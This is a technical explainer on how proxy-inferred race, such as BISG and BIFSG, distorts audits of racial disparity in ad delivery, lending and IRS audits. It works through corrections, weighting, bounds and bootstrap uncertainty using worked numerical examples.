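The first row roughly matches how accurately census-tract income predicts a person's own income in Moss and colleagues' data. If class accounted for all four points, controlling for tract income would lower an auditor's estimate only from 4.0 to 3.8, and she might well conclude that class had little effect.

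Suppose the proxy labels 66% of group A and 93% of group B correctly, which is close to BISG's accuracy for Black and white voters in North Carolina. If the target audience is half A and half B, about 2.5 of the four points remain. The bias is 1.4 points among viewers labelled A and 3.2 among those labelled B, because the viewers labelled B include every member of group A the proxy mislabelled.

### When a noisy control is sure to help

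In these examples the proxy always moves the estimate towards the truth, even if not far enough. An auditor can count on this when four conditions hold:

- There are only two groups.
- The errors are the same for both ads, and are unrelated to whether a person of a given group likes the ad.
- The keener group is keener on both pictures.
- She averages the labelled groups according to their shares among the ads' own viewers.

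The adjusted estimate then lies between the raw estimate and the one she would get by adjusting for true race. In the example, a label of A multiplies the odds that a viewer belongs to group A by four, whichever ad the viewer saw. The ad with more viewers from group A overall therefore also has more of them within each label, so the remaining bias must have the same direction as the original bias. It is smaller because the adjustment removes the part that comes from the ads' different mixes of labels.

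The first condition is the most likely to fail in the United States. Suppose Black viewers like 30% of ads, white viewers 20% and Hispanic viewers 10%, and the picture again has no effect. The viewers of ad 1 are 30% Black, 40% white and 30% Hispanic, and those of ad 2 are 10% Black, 80% white and 10% Hispanic. Both ads have a like rate of 20%, so the raw comparison happens to be correct. The auditor then adds a proxy that identifies every Hispanic surname but doesn't distinguish Black viewers from white ones.

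| Label | Like rate, ad 1 | Like rate, ad 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Not Hispanic | 24.3% | 21.1% |
| All viewers | 20.0% | 20.0% |

After the adjustment, ad 1 appears about 2.5 points better. Two biases had cancelled each other out, and the proxy removed only one. BISG is an imperfect version of this proxy, since surnames identify Hispanic Americans much better than they separate Black Americans from white Americans.

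Weighting the results to match the target audience can also increase the bias. Auditors often do this because they want a result for the whole target audience, not only for the people who saw the ads. Suppose the keener group makes up 90% of one ad's viewers and 60% of the other's, but only 12% of the target audience. If the keener group likes each ad at a rate of 30% and the other group at 10%, the raw bias is 6 points. Using the 80% proxy and weighting to the target audience raises it to 6.7 points, because most of the weight goes to the label under which the two ads' viewers differ most.

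Labels based on online behaviour are likely to violate the second condition. People who like many pages give a platform more data, so it can label them more accurately, and they probably like more ads too.

### Groups with the wrong people in them

To find out whether a platform shows an ad less to Black users, the auditor needs race to form the groups. Let *b* and *w* be the shares of Black and white users who see the ad. Let *x* be the share of people labelled Black who are really white, and *y* the share of people labelled white who are really Black. If the mislabelled people are typical of the group they really belong to, then

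rate for people labelled Black = (1 − *x*) × *b* + *x* × *w*

rate for people labelled white = *y* × *b* + (1 − *y*) × *w*

and subtracting the second from the first gives

measured gap = (*b* − *w*) × (1 − *x* − *y*)

This shrinking of a measured difference towards zero is called *attenuation*. With the error rates that Imana and colleagues found for BISG in North Carolina, the true gap is multiplied by 1 − 0.47 − 0.14, or 0.39, so a gap of 10 percentage points would be measured as about 4. The multiplier is nearer 0.35 after allowing for the 3% or so of each labelled group who are neither Black nor white.

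Attenuation also makes a gap harder to detect. The number of viewers an auditor needs is inversely proportional to the square of the multiplier, so with a multiplier of 0.35 she needs about eight times as many. Grouping viewers by tract income shrinks the gap even more. If tract income misclassifies 38% of the people on each side of the midpoint, the multiplier is 0.24.

Meta's Variance Reduction System, which uses BISG to measure the racial mix of housing ads' audiences, could have the same problem. Suppose the Black share of an ad's audience is 17 percentage points higher than it should be, and the white share is 17 points lower. BISG would label about 66% of the extra Black viewers as Black, but it would also have labeled about 7% of the white viewers they replaced as Black, so the measured Black share would rise by only 10 points. An ad that far off target could just meet the settlement's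 10% limit. This doesn't seem to have happened in the outside test of the system, which measured the skew by recorded race.

### Paired ads with inferred race

Imana and colleagues asked how labelling errors affect a comparison between paired ads. They describe the platform's behaviour with two numbers, *R* and *S*. *R* is the share of the target audience who would see an ad if delivery were fair. *S* is the skew, and a value of 1 means there is none. The platform shows the first ad to a share *R* × *S* of Black users and *R* × (2 − *S*) of white users, and it shows the second ad to a share *R* of each group. If *R* is 10% and *S* is 0.87, the first ad reaches 8.7% of Black users and 11.3% of white users.

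Imana and colleagues prove two theorems about their model. In the first, the platform treats both ads alike, so the labels are equally wrong for both and the auditor correctly measures a skew of zero. In the second, *S* is not 1, and the auditor always understates the true skew. Imana and colleagues had expected errors to exaggerate the skew in some cases as well.

In this example, the target audience is 30,000 people, *R* is 6.5%, and *S* is 0.87. The second ad reaches 975 people on each list. The table gives the results for the first ad, assuming the platform treats people of other races like white users.

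| How the auditor built the lists | Viewers on the "Black" list | Viewers on the "white" list | Share on the "Black" list | Skew | *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded race | 848 | 1,102 | 43.5% | 6.5 points | 4.1 |
| BISG labels | 976 | 1,065 | 47.8% | 2.2 points | 1.4 |

Imana and colleagues use a one-sided test that requires *Z* to exceed 1.64. The auditor would find a clear skew using recorded race but no significant skew using BISG labels.

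They simulated ads over a wide range of values of *S* to see how much skew could go unnoticed. With a target audience of 10,000, or about 650 viewers per ad, audits using BISG labels missed a skew that audits using recorded race would have detected whenever *S* was between about 0.74 and 0.92. At 0.74, a Black user is only 59% as likely as a white user to see the first ad. This range of missed skews narrowed when the audience grew to 30,000 and then to 60,000.

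The hidden range also narrowed when Imana and colleagues required a higher BISG probability before labelling someone's race. Raising the threshold from 50% to 70% cut the share of white people among those labelled Black from 47% to 38%, and raising it to 90% narrowed the range further. They recommend a high threshold when the auditor has enough names to fill her lists.

### Correcting the skew from the platform's totals

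Most methods of correcting for labelling errors require each person's outcome, which an outside auditor never sees. Imana and colleagues found a way to use the totals instead:

1. Apply the labels to voters whose race is on record, and measure the error rates.
2. Take the platform's two counts for the first ad, one for each list. The model has two unknowns, *R* and *S*, so the two counts are enough to solve for both.
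3. Use *R* and *S* to estimate how many of the viewers on each list were really Black and how many were really white.
4. Do the same for the second ad, then repeat the significance test with the estimated numbers.

In the example, the corrected calculation from the 976 and 1,065 viewers gives an *R* of 6.5% and an *S* of 0.87. The first ad then has an estimated 544 Black and 1,429 white viewers, or 27.6% Black, and the second has 625 and 1,265, or 33.1% Black. The skew is 5.5 points, lower than 6.5 only because the two lists together are actually about one-third Black instead of half. *Z* rises to 3.7. In the simulations, the corrected test also detected the skews that the uncorrected test missed.

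The gain in significance is overstated. The platform's counts vary by chance, and the correction nearly triples both the gap between the two lists and the chance variation in that gap. The corrected test ignores the added variation because it treats the estimated numbers as if the platform had reported them. By a rough calculation for this audience, it would find a skew in about one in five pairs of ads that the platform had treated alike, rather than the one in twenty expected of such a test. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that they model only the expected error and leave its variation to future work.

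An auditor can still use both results. The uncorrected test is safer for judging whether there is any skew, because labelling errors can't create one when the platform treats the two ads alike. The correction gives a better estimate of the skew's size, provided she reports a much wider margin of error.

### If delivery follows the neighbourhood

The second theorem and the correction both assume that the platform's skew follows people's true race, regardless of the race BISG would infer for them. Imana and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that Meta chooses viewers using summaries of their behaviour, not BISG, and that such rich data probably track true race more closely than BISG does.

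But behaviour also varies by neighbourhood. Suppose there are two areas with 10,000 users each. The first is 70% Black and 30% white, and the second is the reverse. Everyone has a surname that is equally common among Black and white people, so the proxy labels everyone in the first area Black and everyone in the second white. Both *x* and *y* are 0.3, and the multiplier is 0.4. The table compares three ways a platform might deliver the first ad. In all three, the platform shows the second ad to 6% of everybody.

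| First ad delivered by | Share shown the ad in the mostly Black area | Share shown the ad in the mostly white area | True gap, Black minus white | Gap by label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Black 5.2%, white 6.8% | Black 5.2%, white 6.8% | −1.6 points | −0.6 points |
| Area | Everyone 4% | Everyone 8% | −1.6 points | −4.0 points |
| Both | Black 6%, white 3% | Black 9%, white 6% | +1.8 points | −1.8 points |

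In the first row, delivery depends on race, and the labels understate the gap, as the theorem predicts. In the second row, the true gap is the same size, but it exists only because more Black users live in the area that gets fewer ads. The labels now exaggerate the gap because they divide people by area, and the platform delivers ads by area. The people the proxy mislabels are no longer typical of their group, since Black users in the mostly white area see as many ads as their white neighbours.

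The correction increases the error in this case. Dividing the four-point gap by 0.4 gives an estimate that the platform showed the ad to 1% of Black users and 11% of white users, when the true figures are 5.2% and 6.8%.

In the third row, the labels show a disparity in the wrong direction. The platform favours Black users within each area but favours the mostly white area overall, so an auditor relying on the labels would wrongly accuse it of disadvantaging Black users.

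The first theorem still holds. If the platform distributes both ads across areas in the same way, the labels are equally wrong about both and the auditor finds no skew. But it is no longer true that errors can only hide skew.

Real delivery probably follows both race and area. Facebook's old "African American" label, like BISG, worked best in areas where many other Black people lived. If delivery tends to pick out the same people as BISG, a skew measured with BISG will shrink less than the theorem implies. If 29% of the gap in the example came from delivery by area and the rest from delivery by race, the two errors would cancel and the measured gap would be correct. An auditor could find out which error dominates in North Carolina by running the same pair of ads on lists built from recorded race and on lists built from BISG labels.

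### Labels in lending data

Several analyses had already found that BISG exaggerated racial disparities in car lending, where regulators had used it against Ally. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) set out to explain why in *Fairness Under Unawareness*.

In one example, a lender approves everyone in a high-income area and rejects everyone in a low-income one. The advantaged group makes up 70% of the first area and 30% of the second, so its true approval rate is 40 points higher than the disadvantaged group's. A proxy that labels everyone in the high-income area as advantaged and everyone in the low-income area as disadvantaged gives an estimated gap of 100 points. In a second example, the lender approves the disadvantaged group more often than the advantaged group within each area, at 80% against 70% in the high-income area and 30% against 20% in the low-income one. The advantaged group's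 overall approval rate is still 10 points higher, but the same proxy gives an estimated gap of 46 points.

Chen and colleagues prove that the error in a gap estimated from proxy labels has two sources. The first is variation between places. If Black applicants in mostly Black areas do worse than Black applicants elsewhere, the estimate exaggerates the gap, because only the first group is labelled Black. The second is variation within places. If Black applicants do worse than their white neighbours, mislabelling mixes the two groups and the estimate understates the gap. The attenuation formula covers only the second source.

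They then tested this on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had stated their race. The data lacked surnames, so they used the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract as the proxy. The resulting labels overstated the disparities because they understated approval rates for Black and Hispanic applicants but got the rate for white applicants about right. Both sources of error were present, but variation between places had the larger effect.

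Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made the exaggeration worse. The share of applicants without a label rose from 6.5% to 63%, and the Black applicants who kept a label lived in the most segregated tracts, where approval rates were lowest. Imana and colleagues found the opposite in their simulations, where a higher threshold always helped because outcomes were assumed to depend only on race. When outcomes also depend on place, a purer group can give a worse estimate because its members live in less typical places.

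The low threshold wasn't reliable either. Chen and colleagues warn that its error was smaller because two large biases happened to offset each other, and that these biases may balance differently in other data.

### Weighting people by their probabilities

Chen and colleagues also studied the alternative of keeping the probabilities and counting people as fractions, both among the applicants and among the approvals. They prove that even with accurate probabilities and unlimited data, the estimated rate for a group differs from the true rate by

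− (average covariance, within cells, between belonging to the group and the outcome) ÷ (the group's share of the population)

A *cell* is a set of people whom the proxy can't tell apart, such as everyone with the same surname in the same tract. A *covariance* measures whether two things go together, and here it is simple to work out. If a share π of a cell is Black, and its Black and white members have outcome rates *b* and *w*, the covariance between being Black and the outcome is

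π × (1 − π) × (*b* − *w*)

This term is zero if Black and white people in the same cell have the same rate. If Black people in the cell have a lower rate, the term is negative, and the formula subtracts it, so the estimate for Black people is too high. This happens because weighting in effect gives everyone in a cell the cell's average outcome, which captures differences between cells but misses differences between people within a cell.

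In the ad example with two areas, if the platform delivers by area, neighbours get the same treatment, so both covariances are zero and weighting gives the correct gap of −1.6 points. If it delivers by race, the covariance in each area is 0.7 × 0.3 × −1.6, or about −0.34 points. Dividing by one half and reversing the sign adds 0.67 points to the rate for Black users, raising it from 5.2% to about 5.9%. The rate for white users similarly falls from 6.8% to about 6.1%. The estimated gap is −0.3 points, even closer to zero than the −0.6 points from the labels.

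Weighting works best when a decision depends only on information that the proxy also uses. It works worst when a company treats otherwise similar neighbours differently because of their race, which most people would call discrimination. In the mortgage data, weighting understated the Black–white and Hispanic–white gaps. Most people lived in tracts where white applicants were approved at a higher rate than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

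Weighting has the advantage of only one source of error, so an analyst who has good reason to believe that Black people do worse than their neighbours can treat the weighted gap as a minimum. She can't be as sure of a maximum. Both estimates were too small in the example of delivery by race, so the labelled gap isn't always a maximum, although the mortgage results might suggest that it is.

An ad auditor, who sees only totals, could approximate weighting by grouping voters with similar probabilities into separate lists and getting a count for each. But she would need enough viewers on every list and a way to tell the lists apart in the platform's report.

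### Size and direction in other data

Proxy errors can make disparities look larger or smaller than they are. In *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors*, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023) found that BISG made racial disparities in small-business loan approval look 43% smaller than they were. The understatement was greater for traditional lenders than for financial technology companies. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* cites work by Dong and colleagues in which threshold labels also led to systematic underreporting. An auditor therefore can't assume from the mortgage result that labels will exaggerate disparities in ads, or from these studies that they will understate them.

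Rieke, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Imperfect Inferences*, tested whether proxies for race at least get the direction of a disparity right, using data from Uber users who had stated their race and agreed to let researchers use the information. According to Imana and colleagues' summary of the results, inferred race led to large overestimates and underestimates of disparities, but could still be useful for telling which group was worse off.

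*Imputing Race* (Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez, 2026), a larger comparison, found less encouraging results. It tested seven methods of inferring race on 267,212 loans from the Paycheck Protection Program, which supported American small businesses during the Covid pandemic. The borrowers had stated their race, so the researchers could check each method's estimates of racial gaps in the use of financial technology companies instead of traditional lenders. BIFSG, the version of BISG that adds first names, overstated the Hispanic–white gap by more than 40%, while NamePrism, a machine-learning tool that uses only names, understated it by about 30%. BIFSG also reversed the gap between Black and Hispanic borrowers. BISG, BIFSG and a third method all reversed the gap between Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

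The reversals Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez report were all between two minority groups, where dilution alone can reverse a gap. Suppose the true rates are 20% for white borrowers, 30% for Hispanic borrowers and 32% for Asian borrowers. If 10% of the people labelled Hispanic and 30% of those labelled Asian are really white, the measured rates are 29.0% for Hispanic borrowers and 28.4% for Asian borrowers, which reverses their order. With only two groups, dilution can't reverse a gap unless the labels are worse than guessing, so a reversal with better labels requires errors related to the outcome, as in the third delivery rule above. Audits that compare only Black and white users are therefore less exposed to this problem, but extending them to Hispanic and Asian users would introduce it.

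Choosing the proxy that labels the most people correctly does not guarantee the most accurate estimates of the gaps between groups. Of the seven methods, NamePrism was the worst at identifying Black borrowers, putting them at 3% of the total when they were 24%. Yet its estimates of the Black–Hispanic and Black–Asian gaps were the closest to the truth.

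## What corrections and bounds can recover

Statisticians have several methods for reducing the errors that a proxy introduces, but they designed most of them for organisations, such as lenders and tax offices, that record each person's *outcome* (for example, whether the person got the loan or saw the ad). An ad auditor sees only totals and, as Imana and colleagues point out, has to compare two ads instead of measuring a gap in one decision. The table lists each method's assumptions and requirements.

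| Remedy | Main assumption | Data needed | Can an outside auditor use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses surnames | Surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place | Name, address and outcome for each person | Only by imitating it with uploaded lists |
| Proxy that includes the outcome | People whose race is on record resemble the rest | A sample with both race and outcome | No |
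| Widest possible bounds | The racial mix of each cell is right | Outcome rate and racial mix for each cell | Yes, but the range is usually too wide |
| Bracket between two estimates | Two relationships have the same sign | Outcome rate at each probability, and a sample to check the signs | Partly |
| Correction using measured error rates | Mislabelled people are typical of their true group | A sample with recorded race, and the platform's totals | Yes |

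### A model that uses surnames

Weighting, which counts each person as a fraction of each race, gives the right gap only if race makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same surname and address. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that surname makes no difference among people of the same race who live in the same place and share any other recorded traits.

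The main example is party registration. Weighting assumes that white and Black people named Smith in the same area are equally likely to register as Democrats, which is plainly false in the United States. The new assumption requires only that white people named Smith and white people named Thomas in the same area are equally likely to do so.

Suppose a platform's own records show who saw a job ad in one neighbourhood. Of the people there with surname J, 80% are Black and the rest white, and 7.0% saw the ad. Of those with surname K, 30% are Black, and 9.5% saw it. If surname makes no difference within a race, the rates for Black users (*b*) and white users (*w*) must satisfy

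0.8*b* + 0.2*w* = 7.0%

0.3*b* + 0.7*w* = 9.5%

The only solution is 6% for Black users and 11% for white users, a gap of 5 percentage points. If the two surnames are equally common, weighting gives 7.7% and 8.9%, a gap of only 1.3 points.

Real data contain thousands of surnames and only a few racial groups, so there are far more equations than unknowns. Solving them directly can produce impossible answers, such as a negative rate. McCartan and colleagues therefore fit a model called BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation), which takes BISG probabilities as input and keeps every rate between 0 and 100%. They then average the rates across neighbourhoods, weighted by where members of each race live.

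BIRDiE was tested on a million North Carolina voters whose race was on record. The share of Black voters registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher than the share of white voters. The estimated gap was 24.1 points with weighting, 32.5 with a single race label for each voter, and 48.5 with the preferred version of BIRDiE. BIRDiE therefore removed about 80% of the error left by weighting, using the same BISG probabilities.

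More precise addresses barely improved the result. McCartan and colleagues advise analysts to care more about a proxy's *calibration* than about how many people it labels correctly. A proxy is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people it gives a 30% chance of being Black are Black. They also warn that adding first names can make estimates worse, because parents' choice of first name is often related to their class, which may affect the outcome.

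### Surnames and interest in ads

The surname assumption fails if someone acts on the name itself, as a landlord might when rejecting applicants. It also fails if surnames carry information about ancestry that broad racial categories miss. McCartan and colleagues checked for this by sorting surnames into nine groups by likely origin. Party registration was related to surname group even among voters of the same race in the same place, but most correlations were only about 0.01. Adding the groups to the model changed the estimated registration rates by 1 percentage point on average and 3.6 points at most.

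The assumption that surname is unrelated to the outcome within a racial group is harder to defend for ads. Nguyen is a Vietnamese surname and Patel an Indian one, but BISG counts most people with either name as Asian. An ad for flights to Hanoi will interest more Nguyens than Patels, and Meta's system would probably learn this from the pages people like, even without using surnames. The same could happen with wedding photographs, since wedding customs differ between communities within one racial group. The assumption is more plausible when comparing delivery of a plain warehouse job ad to Black and white users, because many people in both groups share surnames and the ad has little cultural content.

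Even a small surname effect can matter, because the method magnifies it. In the neighbourhood example, suppose everyone with surname K were 1 point more likely to see the ad, whatever their race. The true gap would be 5.5 points, but the equations would give 7.0. Adding surname groups to the model, as McCartan and colleagues did, would help account for national origin but not for differences the groups don't capture, such as religion.

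An outside auditor can't run BIRDiE because she doesn't know which people saw her ad, but she could use the same logic to build her lists. She would choose neighbourhoods with similar racial mixes in two regions, upload people whose surnames are mostly held by Black people from one region and people whose surnames are mostly held by white people from the other, and then repeat the test with the regions swapped. If the lists were 80% and 30% Black, the measured skew between two ads would be about half the true skew, so she would double the measured figure.

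This version, which matches neighbourhoods, assumes only that mislabelled people are typical of people of their own race in similar neighbourhoods. The aggregate-count correction that Imana and colleagues propose makes a stronger assumption, that mislabelled people are typical of their race in every respect, including where they live. But the auditor would need about four times as many viewers as she would if race were recorded, and few surnames are distinctive enough to supply a long list.

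The model could also help control for race when race is not observed. McCartan and colleagues used it to estimate party registration by race separately for voters and nonvoters in 2020. A summary measure of error was 0.051, compared with 0.196 for weighting. If Meta grouped viewers by the picture they saw instead of by turnout, it could estimate how often Black and white viewers liked each wedding photograph. Viewers of the same race who saw different pictures could still differ in other ways.

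### Proxies that include the outcome

A person's outcome can help predict their race. Suppose a lender rejects 30% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants in a neighbourhood where half the applicants are Black. A proxy based only on address gives everyone a 50% chance of being Black, so weighting by that probability produces an estimated rejection rate of 20% for both groups. But 75% of the rejected applicants are Black, compared with 44% of those approved. A proxy that used those figures would recover the true rates of 30% and 10%.

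*Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* offers two proxies of this kind:

- Contextual BISG starts with the census counts for each neighbourhood and updates them with people whose race and outcome are both on record. It calculates separate probabilities for each outcome, such as approved and rejected. It also relies on the assumption that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race.
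- The other method gives BISG's probabilities, the outcome and facts such as income to a machine-learning model, which learns to predict race from them.

The paper proves that such a proxy gives an unbiased estimate of the gap if it is right on average among people with each outcome. Among approved applicants, for instance, the average predicted chance of being Black must equal the share who are Black. Ordinary BISG can be right on average for a whole population but wrong on average among people with a given outcome.

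The researchers tried the machine-learning version on 1.46 million mortgage applications from five eastern states. The data had no names, so the basic proxy used only census tracts. The machine-learning version estimated approval rates more accurately than the basic proxy for all four racial groups studied, and the basic proxy was especially poor for Black and Hispanic applicants. In a second test, on about 200,000 North Carolina voters, contextual BISG estimated the racial make-up of each political party almost perfectly. BISG and two of its variants made larger errors, especially for minority groups.

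These tests favored the new methods. The researchers trained the mortgage model on 70% of the applications, or about a million people with recorded race, and tested it on the rest. Anyone with that many labelled applications could calculate approval rates by race directly. The methods would be most useful when the labelled sample is small or comes from a slightly different population, but results from a random split of a large dataset are weak evidence of how well they work in either case.

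A platform could use such a proxy if enough of its users stated their race. An outside auditor would need a group of people whose race she knew and whose exposure to the ad she could observe. A volunteer panel can provide such a group, but the one described earlier was too small to study any individual ad.

### The widest range the data allow

An analyst who distrusts all these assumptions can use *partial identification*, which derives the range of gaps consistent with the data when the data cannot determine a single value. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) applies this method to an analyst with two separate datasets. One contains outcomes and proxies, and the other, such as the census, contains race and proxies, but neither contains both race and outcomes. The paper proves that no amount of such data can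 determine the gap unless the proxies perfectly predict either race or the outcome in almost every cell.

Suppose 2,000 people apply for a loan, 1,000 from each of two cells. The analyst knows each cell's racial mix and number of approvals, but not who was approved.

| Cell | Black applicants | White applicants | Approvals | Fewest approvals that could be Black | Most approvals that could be Black |
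|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 600 | 500 | 600 |
| 2 | 100 | 900 | 900 | 0 | 100 |
| Both | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 700 |

The lender approved 600 people in cell 1, where only 100 applicants are white, so at least 500 of those approved were Black. In cell 2, all 900 approvals could have gone to white applicants. Across both cells, the lender approved between 50% and 70% of Black applicants. The remaining approvals went to white applicants, whose approval rate is 100% if the Black rate is 50% and 80% if it is 70%. The Black rate is therefore 10 to 50 percentage points lower than the white rate. This range is wide, but it rules out equal approval rates without any assumption about how the lender made its decisions.

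The method works much less well for ads, because most eligible people never see a given ad. If a platform showed an ad to 40 people in cell 1 and 80 in cell 2 of the same two cells, all 120 could be Black or all 120 could be white, so the gap could be anything from 12 points in favour of Black users to 12 points against them. If the cells were 99% and 1% Black, the range would shrink to 2 to 6 points against Black users, but a surname and an address rarely identify race that well.

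Kallus and colleagues tested their bounds on 14,903 mortgage applications, using county and income as proxies for race. Every range they calculated for the gap in approval rates between one race and the rest contained the true gap, but none ruled out a gap of zero. When they also assumed that the relation between race and approval changes only gradually with income, they could conclude from the income-based range that white applicants were approved at a higher rate than Black applicants or at about the same rate.

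The bounds were more useful in a medical example with stronger proxies. Some genetic variants affect how much of the blood thinner warfarin a patient needs and are also related to ancestry. With these variants as proxies, the bounds showed that a dosing formula was less likely to predict a high dose for Asian patients who needed one than for other patients who did. An ad auditor has no comparable proxy. She could calculate the bounds from the platform's totals if she knew how many eligible users of each race lived in each place, but she could rarely determine from them which group saw more of an ad.

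### Bracketing the gap in tax audits

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, got a much narrower range by adding assumptions about direction. They studied about 148 million American tax returns for 2014. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited about 0.5% of them, asking the taxpayer to show that the return was correct. The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, so the researchers inferred it using BIFSG.

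In Elzayn and colleagues' study of IRS audits, the bounds of Kallus and colleagues could not even show whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than others. Audits are rare, as is exposure to a particular ad, and only 4.4% of taxpayers had at least a 90% probability of being Black. Elzayn and colleagues instead used two estimates that they expected to err in opposite directions.

One was the weighted gap. The other, the linear gap, is the slope of a straight line relating the chance of an audit to the probability of being Black. In effect, it extends the line to people who are certainly Black and people who are certainly not. With accurate probabilities and plenty of data,

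weighted gap = true gap − *C*₁ ÷ (variance of being Black)

linear gap = true gap + *C*₂ ÷ (variance of the probability)

Here *C*₁ is the average covariance between being Black and being audited among people with the same probability of being Black. It is positive if Black taxpayers are audited more often than non-Black taxpayers with the same probability. *C*₂ is the average covariance between that probability and being audited among people of the same race. It is positive if taxpayers with typically Black names and neighbourhoods are audited more often than others of their own race.

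If both are positive, the weighted gap is too low and the linear gap is too high, so the true gap lies between them. If both are negative, the weighted gap is too high and the linear gap is too low, but the true gap still lies between them. If the signs differ, both estimates miss in the same direction and don't bracket the true gap.

Elzayn and colleagues had reasons to expect both signs to be positive. Black Americans are less likely to be married, and unmarried people may face more audits when they claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to people with low earnings. Names and addresses don't fully reveal who is married, so audit rates should still differ by race among people with the same estimated probability of being Black. There is also evidence that Black people with distinctively Black names tend to be poorer, and the chance of an audit falls as income rises over part of the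 income range.

The weighted estimate was that the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The linear estimate of the gap was 1.34 percentage points. The IRS therefore audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of others, a wide range, but one that shows a large gap even at the low end.

To check the signs, Treasury economists matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina's voter register. Both covariances were clearly positive, and matches in six other states gave similar results. But among people who did not claim the tax credit, the economists could not establish the sign of *C*₂, and the true gap in the North Carolina sample was slightly larger than the linear estimate. A bracket that is valid for a whole population may therefore fail for part of it.

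The bracket can fail for ads, as shown by the earlier example of a platform delivering an ad in two areas, one 70% Black and the other 30%. The table gives the gap in exposure, Black minus white, under the same three delivery rules.

| First ad delivered by | True gap | Weighted estimate | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | −1.6 points | −0.3 points | −1.6 points |
| Area | −1.6 points | −1.6 points | −10.0 points |
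| Both | +1.8 points | −0.7 points | −4.5 points |

When the platform delivers ads by race or by area, one estimate equals the true value, so the true value lies at one end of the bracket. In the last row, the signs differ, and both estimates wrongly suggest that the platform disadvantaged Black users.

An outside auditor could calculate both estimates from totals, because they need only the share of people at each probability of being Black who saw the ad. She could upload a list of voters for each probability, drawing each list from a different television market, and read the counts from the location column. But not knowing how many people on each list have accounts would distort the shares, as would differences between the markets.

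She would also need recorded race to check the signs. She could do that in North Carolina, but she wouldn't need the bracket there. In New York she would have to assume that the signs carried over from North Carolina. This is a weaker assumption than exact error rates carrying over, but it is still risky because each ad can follow a different delivery pattern.

### Error rates are estimates too

A correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. Imana and colleagues measured their error rates on 100,000 voters, so chance had little effect. In a state without racial data, an auditor might have to write to a few hundred randomly chosen people on her lists and ask their race.

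Suppose she gets answers from 200 people labelled Black and 200 labelled white, and finds the same error rates as in the North Carolina data. The multiplier is then 0.39, so she would correct a measured gap of 4 points to about 10. With so few answers, the multiplier could plausibly be between 0.31 and 0.47, which puts the corrected gap between about 8 and 13 points. With 2,000 answers from each list, the corrected gap would be between about 9.6 and 11 points. Neither range for the gap includes chance variation in the platform's counts.

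A *bootstrap* measures this kind of uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the data, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the answer each time. Analysts who use BISG usually resample only the people whose outcomes they are studying and treat the race probabilities as exact. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024), Lu and colleagues propose a *dual-bootstrap*, which also redraws the figures behind the probabilities. The individual answers to the census survey behind each neighbourhood's racial mix are not public, so they draw new neighbourhood figures from a normal distribution instead of resampling the survey.

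In their simulations, the extra step generally made little difference for BISG. They suggest this is because BISG is a fairly rigid model whose inputs come from large samples. When Elzayn and colleagues applied the dual-bootstrap to the tax data, their estimates became only slightly less precise.

The ordinary margin of error accounts for chance but not for a wrong assumption. In the tax study, it put the weighted gap between 0.81 and 0.82 points, while the bounds ran from 0.81 to 1.34. A reader who saw only the narrower interval would greatly overestimate how precisely the researchers knew the gap.

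The same idea would help an ad auditor with a few hundred validated labels even more, because her error rates are much less certain than the census figures. She could resample her validation data, simulate new viewer counts for each list, apply the correction, and repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results would give her an interval that reflects chance variation in both the validation sample and the viewer counts.

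### Using error rates in another place

A proxy's error rates change when the racial mix changes, even if the proxy identifies members of each group as accurately as before. Suppose a proxy labels 66% of Black people and 7% of white people as Black, close to BISG's rates in North Carolina. The table applies this proxy to two invented states that contain only Black and white people.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
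|---|---|---|
| Black share of the population | 22% | 5% |
| White share of people labelled Black | 27% | 67% |
| Black share of people labelled white | 9% | 2% |
| A true gap of 10 points is measured as | 6.3 points | 3.1 points |

An auditor who took her error rates from state 1 would correct the 3.1-point gap in state 2 to 4.9 points, half the true gap. If she knew state 2's racial mix, she could recalculate the rates. But the 66% and 7% would probably change too, since BISG depends on how segregated neighbourhoods are.

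Elzayn and colleagues partly addressed this by re-weighting their North Carolina taxpayers to resemble the national population in age and other recorded traits. The voter data also suggested that BIFSG underestimated the chance that people claiming the tax credit were Black, but adjusting the probabilities left the estimated gaps much the same. Their checks in other states were limited to those that record voters' race, and auditors who need a proxy usually work in places without such records.

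Even within one state, voters may not be representative of a platform's users. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* concludes that BISG still needs refinement for LinkedIn's own members. In the 2021 job-ad audit, LinkedIn matched only about 12% of an uploaded list, so the error rate among the matched people could have differed from the rate on the whole list. The ad system being audited then selects which of the matched people see an ad. If it favours Black users in mostly Black neighbourhoods, whom BISG tends to label correctly, the error rate among viewers labelled Black will be lower than the rate on the list.
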